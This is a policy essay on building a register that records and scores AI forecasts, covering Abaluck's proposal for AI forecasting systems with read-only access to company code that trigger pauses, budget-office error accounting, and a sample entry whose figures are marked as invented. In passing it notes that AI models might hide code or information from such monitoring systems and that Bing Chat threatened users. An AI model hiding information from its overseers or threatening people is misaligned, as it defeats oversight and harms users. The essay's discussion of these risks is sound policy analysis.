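The most serious objection is that the most important claims resolve too late. Chan and colleagues warn that it may be too late to act once an intelligence explosion begins. If they are right, a good score for their forecast would come too late for anyone to use. thezvi writes, "Past predictive failures are not what is important. What matters is what happens next." He also warns against plans that fail if the crucial events come later than 2027, so he isn't asking anyone to rely on a single date.

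Evaluators can partly test a projection by scoring claims that follow from the same reasoning but can be checked sooner. Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent in the five months to August 2026. If the share followed an S-shaped logistic curve through those two points, it would pass 50 per cent in mid-October and 90 per cent in mid-January 2027. Someone who expects the work to be hard to automate could register a much lower figure, and both forecasts could be scored within months. However, Anthropic itself measures the share, and a correct forecast of it would not show that progress will become ten times as fast.

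Advocates may also register only the predictions they are almost sure of. Suppose a campaigner registers ten predictions that benchmark scores will rise, gives each a 95 per cent chance, and is well calibrated. The expected Brier score is about 0.05, which is excellent, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the unregistered claim that AI will cause a disaster. Companies also have a legal reason to be cautious, because if a developer registers a 5 per cent chance that its model will contribute to mass deaths, lawyers can quote the figure in court after an accident. A voluntary register would therefore tend to collect the claims that matter least, unless someone other than the advocate chooses which ones to include.

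A register can also make guesses seem more authoritative than they are. In the forum discussion *How quick and big*, a commenter objected to a paper that forecast how sharply progress would accelerate once AI automates AI research. Half of the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five AI company employees to guess. The commenter thought it useful to share crude estimates, but feared that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence. An official register with scores to two decimal places would carry the same risk, especially in its early years, when each score would cover only a few outcomes.

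The last objection is that demanding a track record delays action. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this argument about evidence in general, with Newsom's veto as one of its examples. It argues that an excessive standard of evidence can prevent governments from ever obtaining the evidence, much of which companies control. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and unprecedented harms leave no data until they happen.

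Casper and colleagues use the Challenger space shuttle to show that a good safety record can mislead. Challenger flew nine times without disaster and broke apart on its tenth flight. The nine safe flights were weak evidence that the risk was low, and they gave engineers little reason to dismiss the warnings. Years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence of low risk.

They also describe how industries facing regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change promoted doubts about the science and called for more research. A demand that forecasters first prove their accuracy could serve the same purpose, because it would sound scientific and nobody could meet it for an event that has never happened. These cases show that companies can abuse calls for evidence, but not how often such calls are mistaken, because the danger turned out to be real in all four. A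 fair estimate would also have to count warnings that came to nothing.

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue against waiting to adopt process rules, such as requirements for incident reports and independent risk assessments, because these rules produce the missing evidence. A duty to register projections would itself be a process rule, so their argument supports collecting scores but counts against making legislators wait for them.

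### Acting on a small probability

A rule can be worth having even if the event it guards against will probably never occur. Suppose a catastrophe would cost L, the rule costs C a year, and it lowers the annual chance of catastrophe from p₀ to p₁. On expected cost alone, the rule is worthwhile if

(p₀ − p₁) · L > C.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. A rule that costs $2 billion a year and halves that chance prevents an expected loss of 0.005 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion a year, which is more than twice its cost. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 95 per cent with the rule and 90 per cent without it. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore the most likely result either way, and critics who then called the rule a waste of $20 billion would be judging it by an outcome that its supporters had also expected.

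The quiet decade wouldn't prove the supporters right either. With these costs, the rule breaks even if the original risk is 0.4 per cent a year. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent should reject the rule, since it would prevent an expected loss of only $0.5 billion a year. Scoring can't settle who is right about the risk, because catastrophe probabilities are too hard to test. But the break-even point also depends on the rule's $2 billion cost and on whether it halves the risk. Evaluators can check the cost within a year or two, and can sometimes test the rule's effect on smaller incidents.

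Anyone can abuse the calculation by assuming a loss large enough to justify almost any rule. A rule may also create risks, for example by driving research into secret projects, and p₁ should include them. Still, the break-even figure shows legislators what is in dispute. Newsom and Wiener agreed that catastrophe was worth preventing, but neither the veto message nor the reply quoted above gave the probability at which SB 1047 would have been worth its cost.

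### Recording, weighting and triggering

People who argue about scoring often have different proposals in mind. The most modest is to register projections and publish their scores, with no further consequences. A stronger proposal is to give more weight to advice from forecasters with better scores. The strongest is to automatically restrict what a company may do when a forecast probability exceeds a set level.

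The objections are weaker against proposals that only keep a record of forecasts than against those that give forecasters influence. A late record does no harm because nobody has to wait for it. Selective registration makes the record less useful but doesn't directly distort any decision. Forecasters have a stronger motive to choose easy questions once scores bring influence. If a forecast can stop a product launch worth billions, companies also have a motive to influence the forecaster.

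Weighting also assumes that skill carries over from the questions that have resolved to those that matter. The evidence for this is poor. Neither the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament nor the 2025 AI survey found a clear relation between short-term accuracy and long-term views. The assumption is even harder to justify for Plan A, which supposes that the United States makes only good choices while other countries behave as they naturally would. Even if Kokotajlo predicted AI progress well, that is weak evidence that he can predict how China would respond to an American proposal.

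Weighting advisers by their records often wouldn't change the decision. Suppose one adviser puts the annual risk at 1 per cent and another at 10 per cent. Both estimates are above the break-even point of 0.4 per cent in the example above, so any weighted average of them is too. Weighting can change the decision only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of that point. A legislator could check this first and, if they fall on the same side, avoid an argument about who has the better record.

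### Abaluck's tripwire

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes a detailed scheme for using forecasts to trigger regulation. A government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting systems built on advanced AI models. Each system would have read-only access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes, and would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company went ahead with its plans. If the probability exceeded a set threshold, the regulator would intervene, most naturally by pausing further development. The company could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period and, in the fuller version, after a human audit.

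The scheme's main attraction is that it could work before anyone demonstrates a dangerous ability. Three bills before Congress would instead each create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Abaluck worries that measured abilities may be a poor guide to danger, or may appear only after a more dangerous change that nobody measured.

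He also specifies unusually carefully how a forecast would be resolved. His worked example is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people by 1 June 2029, if OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. Access to the model must have been a necessary or substantial cause. This is far clearer than anything in the table above, but investigators might still disagree about the cause, and if OpenAI adopted only some of the listed safeguards, it could be unclear whether the condition had been met.

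Using data from ForecastBench, a standing test of forecasting, Abaluck finds that the best AI models have improved and are now about as accurate as the median member of the public, but still worse than superforecasters. No human forecasts are available for the later questions, so he links the earlier and later periods through AI models that answered questions in both. He doesn't claim that AI models can already do the job. He would require that they first be shown to be accurate on events that resolve often, such as release dates, benchmark results and security incidents, and would use superforecasters alongside them until then. Systems with inside information might well pass this test, but they could still be badly wrong about rare disasters, just as forecasters in the wet-lab trial greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed.

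The tripwire would also keep evaluators from detecting false alarms. Suppose companies plan 100 releases and the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The forecasting system gives a 12 per cent chance for 20 releases, which the regulator blocks, and 1 per cent for the other 80. If the true risk was 1 per cent for all 100, the system overstated the risk of the blocked releases twelvefold, but evaluators can score only its forecasts for the other 80, which were correct. Regulators could detect the error by letting a random sample of the blocked releases proceed, but that would be unacceptable if the forecasts might be right.

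A threshold on the level of risk can also block the wrong releases, because it ignores how much risk each release adds. Suppose regulators block a release when the forecast chance of disaster reaches 10 per cent. If the chance is 12 per cent with a model's release and 11 per cent without it, because rival models are nearly as dangerous, they would block the model and reduce the risk by only one percentage point. They would allow a model that raises the chance from 1 per cent to 8 per cent, although blocking it would reduce the risk by seven points. Abaluck acknowledges that decision-makers would ideally compare the risk under different policies. He thinks such forecasts would depend heavily on the details of each policy, and that his simpler forecasts can show that some action is needed, though not which action.

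How the system combines several risks also matters. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the largest single risk. Five independent disasters with a 9 per cent chance each would then stay below a 10 per cent threshold, although the chance of at least one is 38 per cent. He leaves the threshold for later analysis, but gives a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year as an example that clearly demands action, and notes that much smaller risks could justify a shutdown.

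To protect trade secrets, the forecasting systems would output only probabilities, plus sealed explanations for the regulator. A company could then lose a year's revenue because of a probability whose basis the public can't examine. Abaluck also expects that companies, or the AI models themselves, may hide information. He proposes severely penalizing companies that do so and using several forecasting systems of different origin, but concedes that probably no one could entirely prevent models from hiding code.

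These problems are much less serious if a high forecast leads first to an audit. An unnecessary audit costs far less than an unnecessary pause, and the auditors' findings would partly check the forecast. In Casper and colleagues' terms, an unproven forecast is a better basis for a process rule than for a substantive one.

### Predictions of what regulation will cost

Projections by opponents of regulation should be registered and scored too. OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can now test that claim. But OpenAI could have said how many researchers or companies would leave, by when, and how many would leave even without the bill. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. If an opponent had forecast that the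 state would have fewer than 25 by 2027 with the bill and at least 30 without it, the second forecast could still be scored after the veto.

After a law passes, its costs are usually easier to score than its benefits, because companies start paying for audits and paperwork immediately, while a prevented disaster can't be observed. Supporters' claims about cost also need checking. Casper and colleagues expect that many of their proposed process rules would be trivial for developers who already plan similar steps. Evaluators could test this by asking how many extra staff those developers hired.

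*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared cost estimates made before 28 environmental and workplace regulations took effect with later studies of the same regulations. The estimate of total cost was too high for 14 of the rules and too low for only 3. This is some reason to be sceptical of warnings of ruinous costs. However, many of the estimates came from regulators, so the study is weaker evidence about figures from the companies that a rule would affect.

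For rules by the US environmental and workplace safety agencies, estimates of the cost per unit, such as each tonne of pollution removed, were often accurate, and were too high about as often as too low. Total costs were lower than estimated largely because the rules achieved less than expected, partly due to some companies not complying. Unit cost estimates were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, where unexpected innovation seems to have made compliance cheaper.

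The same could happen with AI audits. Suppose a regulator expects 50 developers to pay $2 million each, a total of $100 million, but the actual total is $40 million. If the price of an audit fell to $800,000 for all 50, the rule was cheaper than its opponents feared. If audits still cost $2 million but only 20 developers had one, the price forecast was right and 30 developers went unaudited.

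## What would a register of AI projections contain?

A useful entry would record a claim, a deadline, a probability, the assumptions behind them and the rules for judging the result. Some of these practices already exist. Under a European Union code, AI developers estimate when their models will reach more dangerous levels of ability, and the British and American budget offices compare their own forecasts with the outcomes every year.

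### Estimates that developers already make

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies that sign the chapter write a safety framework, in which they generally divide each serious risk into tiers by what a model can do. The chapter also requires them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, justify the estimate, and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

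These estimates would suit a register because the tiers have to be measurable. Companies must also give the EU's AI Office unredacted copies of the framework and every update within five business days of confirming each. Every update includes a date, a version number and an explanation of what changed, so the office could see whether a company kept pushing back its estimate for the same event.

The estimates may still be difficult to score. A company may give a range such as "between 2027 and 2029" without saying how confident it is, and then nobody can tell whether an arrival in 2030 should count as a surprise. The company also defines the tiers and decides what to train, so it has some control over the date.

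Signatories must check at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. Neither check expressly includes comparing past estimates with what happened. The nearest requirement is that they consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when setting safety margins.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, includes a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers. In the August version, a model reaches one tier if it can complete, half of the time, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of machine-learning researchers.

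People could disagree about how to apply even this definition. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but its tasks included general software engineering and cybersecurity, and someone would have to decide whether those tasks count as realistic machine-learning projects. Researchers' own impressions of their speed would also be poor evidence, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed.

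Dated estimates could also spread beyond Europe. METR notes that California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If estimating timelines becomes normal practice under the EU code, developers might have to address it in California too.

### How budget offices explain their misses

Budget forecasters face the same problem as epidemic modellers, because a government may change its policies after they publish. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility and the US Congressional Budget Office both assume that existing or announced policy will continue. When a forecast is wrong, they have to decide how much of the error to attribute to that assumption.

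British law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) covers the financial year 2024–25. In March 2024 the office expected the government to borrow £87 billion in that financial year, but the government borrowed £152 billion. Nearly all of the £65 billion gap came from spending, which was £64 billion above the forecast.

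The office divides such gaps into four categories: policies announced after the forecast, differences in the economy, changes in how statisticians classify items, and the remainder, which it treats as a forecasting difference. New policies accounted for £26 billion of the extra spending and the economy for £18 billion, which left about £19 billion as a forecasting difference.

The same categories show where the office was lucky. Government receipts came within £0.4 billion of the March 2024 forecast only because two errors cancelled out. A stronger economy than forecast, in cash terms, raised receipts by £20 billion, and forecasting differences lowered them by about the same amount.

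Reclassification can make a forecast look much worse than it was. Officials moved Scotland's block grant, about £45 billion, from one spending category to another. This explains more than half of the apparent error in the forecast of departmental spending, although it had no effect on total spending or borrowing. Similarly, if the maintainers of an AI benchmark change its tasks, forecasts about that benchmark can look less accurate than they were.

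The Congressional Budget Office (2026) added the estimated effects of later laws to its June 2024 projection for the 2025 fiscal year before comparing it with the outcome. It counted the remaining difference as error, and by this measure it had overestimated the deficit by $214 billion, or 0.7 per cent of GDP.

More than half of that error came from customs duties, which rose after the administration increased tariffs. The office adjusts for new laws but counts the effects of unusual administrative decisions as errors, because they can be hard to isolate. Without customs duties, the overestimate falls to $95 billion, or 0.3 per cent of GDP. For the office's January 2025 projection, excluding them turns an overestimate of $101 billion into an underestimate of $13 billion.

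The British categories would presumably count a decision to raise tariffs as a policy change. The same miss can therefore look like poor forecasting or like an unforeseeable event, depending on the rule. When tariffs made its record look worse, the American office kept its usual rule and also published figures that excluded customs duties. A register could likewise apply the rule chosen beforehand and report other calculations as extras.

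Both offices value a new policy at its originally estimated cost, so if a tax cut costs twice the estimate, the excess counts as a forecasting error. An AI forecaster could similarly state in advance how long a three-month pause in training would delay a particular ability. If the pause happened, the forecaster could attribute only that much delay to it.

The British office has also checked the scenarios it published in July 2020. It focused on the central scenario because its official forecast, from March, predated the first lockdown. That scenario is more informative about the economy after COVID-19, but the office chose it with hindsight, so it was right to publish the comparison with the March forecast as well.

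Inflation-adjusted economic output stayed within the range of the three scenarios. But all three assumed the same path for inflation, which proved far too low. By 2024–25, spending was £216 billion higher than in the central scenario and receipts were £180 billion higher, yet borrowing as a share of GDP was still roughly as projected. A register with only the borrowing figure would have made the projection look fairly good and left out the very large errors in spending and receipts.

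### What forecasters should state

Epidemiologists have a checklist, EPIFORGE, for reporting epidemic forecasting research. It lists 19 items for authors to report (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021, *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*). A panel of 46 people, including modellers and users of models, helped choose the items by rating each proposed one from 1 to 10.

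The checklist covers the outcome being forecast, how far ahead the forecast runs and why, where the data come from, and what the model assumes. Authors should also explain the uncertainty, justify their method of scoring and compare the forecast with a simple alternative where possible. A time-stamped version number lets readers confirm that a forecast came before the outcome.

Pollett and colleagues wrote their 19 items for research papers about epidemics, where official counts usually supply the outcome. None of the items provides for a person to decide the result or for a measure that changes before the deadline. AI forecasts need both provisions, given that Epoch AI had to correct 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems and OpenAI withdrew its support for two coding tests within a year.

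*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines the assumptions behind AI safety tests. Developers usually test a model on proxy tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, and treat the model's failure on these tasks as evidence that it is safe. This inference requires that developers have thought of every relevant danger, that testers have drawn out the model's best performance, and that any model that could do the dangerous task could also do the proxy.

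Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. Developers watch for precursors, milder abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one, and plan to stop when they find them. This works only if the precursor appears early enough for a test to find it before the dangerous ability appears. Suppose a developer tests its models only when *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better methods) doubles. A test at twice the starting level finds nothing. If the precursor appears at 2.2 times the starting level and the dangerous ability at 3.3 times, the next test, at four times, finds both.

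Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions, where this is safe, and outside experts to review the justifications. Regulators could then halt development if the justifications were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart believe several of the assumptions can't currently be justified, so a strict version of their rule would stop the development of high-risk systems now.

People who reject such a halt can still support disclosure. A register should include assumptions that nobody can justify, because they show readers where a forecast is most likely to fail. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that forecasts based on these tests had no track record when they wrote, and that there may be few model generations in which to build one before models become dangerous. That is a good reason to start recording such forecasts early.

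### One entry filled in

The example below takes Chan and colleagues' projection that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028 and adds a probability and a rule for deciding whether it came true. Everything marked "invented" is an illustration, and none of the probabilities come from Chan and colleagues.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | One AI system completes at least half (invented) of a set of 40 (invented) unpublished machine-learning research projects, each of which took a skilled researcher two months (invented) |
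| Test of success | The system gets no human help after the written instructions, and judges who don't know who did the work rate it at least as good as the researcher's |
| Date registered | 1 January 2027 (invented) |
| Deadline | 30 June 2028 (exact day invented) |
| Probability | 35% (invented) |
| Interval | The best system completes between 10% and 80% of the projects, with 80% confidence (all invented) |
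| Driver | The largest training run uses at least 10 times (invented) as much computing power as the largest in 2026; the chance of this is 80% (invented) |
| Conditional probabilities | 40% (invented) if computing power reaches that level, 15% (invented) if it doesn't |
| Baseline | 50%, from a trend rule with an invented starting point |
| Data source | Results from an independent laboratory that keeps the projects private |
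| Resolver | Three (invented) researchers with no financial stake in an AI company, who decide by 30 September 2028 (invented) |
| If the test changes | The original set decides the result, but if more than 10 (invented) projects prove faulty, the resolvers drop those and require half of the rest |
| If the test is withdrawn | The resolvers use a reserve set of 20 (invented) similar projects |
| Revisions | The author may add new, dated probabilities but can't delete old ones; corrections to the result count until 31 December 2028 (invented) |

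The overall probability follows from the conditional ones, since 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 15 = 35 per cent.

In the baseline, the best system has a time horizon of 16 hours (an invented figure) at the start of 2027. Two months of work is about 330 hours, or 4.4 doublings from 16. If horizons double every four months, a system reaches 330 hours in mid-June 2028, just before the deadline. If they double every seven months, it takes until July 2029. Giving both rates equal weight therefore means a 50 per cent chance of meeting the deadline. This baseline is crude, partly because research projects may be harder for AI than METR's tasks of the same length.

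The definition of "months-long" matters almost as much as the forecast. If it means six months instead of two, the trend would need another 1.6 doublings, which would take about six months at the faster rate. In mid-2028, a supporter using two-month projects and a critic using six-month ones could therefore disagree about whether the original claim had come true.

### Three possible outcomes

The table gives Brier scores, for which lower is better. All the results are invented.

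| Outcome | Overall forecast | Baseline | Forecast of computing power | Conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold met: the best system completes 23 of 40 projects (invented), and computing power grows more than tenfold (invented) | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Threshold not met: the best system completes 12 of 40 (invented), and computing power grows only sixfold (invented) | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
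| Measure withdrawn: both sets leak (invented), and computing power grows more than tenfold (invented) | 0.12 or 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 or 0.36 |

If the threshold is met, the trend rule scores better than the author, who thought success less likely than not. If it isn't met, the author scores better overall but did badly on computing power. Readers can then see that the author was too confident about the driver, while the 15 per cent chance given for slower growth looks reasonable. One entry can't show whether the author is a good forecaster, but many entries scored this way could show whether the mistakes usually come from the drivers or from the reasoning about them.

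Both results also fall inside the author's interval, so its interval score is 70 percentage points either way.

If only the main set leaks, the resolvers can use the reserve set. If a system completes 8 of the 20 projects in that set (an invented result), the threshold isn't met and the overall score is 0.12. If both sets leak, nobody can tell whether a system did the research or had seen the answers. The register should then mark the entry as unresolved and show both scores the forecast might have received. Deleting the entry would hide how often AI measures fail.

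An entry should get the worse of the two scores if the forecaster's own company withdrew the measure. Otherwise the company could withdraw a measure whenever the forecast was about to score badly. The German and Polish forecasting protocol discouraged a similar tactic by giving teams the worst competing score for any forecast they skipped.

### Who should run the register

The budget offices grade their own forecasts, but other bodies supply the outcomes. The British office, for example, takes its borrowing figures from the Office for National Statistics. An AI company that forecasts its own progress, runs the tests and decides what counts as success has no such check. A register should therefore let companies write forecasts but have someone else determine the results.

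Outside testers could supply many of those results. Under the EU code, companies generally have to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, and the companies normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This access doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, which may be the first to automate research. METR's imaginary developer promises to disclose the AI research abilities of its internal models too.

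The EU's AI Office already receives the companies' estimates and could keep a register of them, though it may not have enough staff. When the Code came out, the independent experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that nobody at the office had the job of following the frontier of AI development and thinking about the implications. They called for a foresight unit with strong technical experience. Scoring old estimates would suit such a unit. However, companies may give a regulator vaguer forecasts than they would give a body with no power over them.

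Politicians' and campaigners' claims need a more independent registrar. The public could hardly trust California's government to grade Newsom's predictions about SB 1047, or a campaign group to grade its opponents' claims. A university could do the work with public money, much as the American COVID-19 forecasting hub did. It should also have a legal duty to publish the results, like the British budget office's, even if they are embarrassing.

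The registrar should choose the claims, because advocates would tend to submit only safe ones. It could draft an entry for every dated projection that supporters or opponents cite at a legislative hearing, then ask the author to fill in the missing numbers. If the author declined, the entry would leave the probability blank, which would be useful for legislators to see even before the projection's deadline.

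### Handling confidential forecasts

A company that expects to reach a higher cyber risk tier next spring may not want rivals to know, since the date could reveal when its next model will be ready. The EU code preserves commercial confidentiality for information sent to the AI Office. The simplest compromise is for the registrar to seal a forecast until its deadline passes, then publish it with its score.

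A company that doesn't trust the registrar with its forecast can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. Once the company releases the text, anyone can check that it matches the code. If the text contained only a percentage, rivals could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 until one matched, so the company has to add a long random string to the text before hashing it. It also has to reveal every forecast it has hashed. Otherwise it could hash ten forecasts with different dates and reveal only the one that came true.

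The European Commission's safety chapter also lets companies draw on aggregate forecasts made with other companies, and a registrar could publish the average immediately. Publishing only the average keeps each company's forecast private if enough companies take part. If there were just two, each could work out the other's forecast from the average.

Some supporting evidence may have to stay secret even after the deadline. Barnett and Thiergart would withhold details that could alert malicious people to new ways of causing harm, and Pollett and colleagues ask authors who withhold data or code to explain why. A register could publish that explanation along with the opinion of outside experts who had seen the evidence. Readers would still have to trust those experts, as they did when Anthropic redacted much of METR's study. But publishing the claim, the probability and the result after the deadline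 will rarely be dangerous, and readers need only those to check the score.
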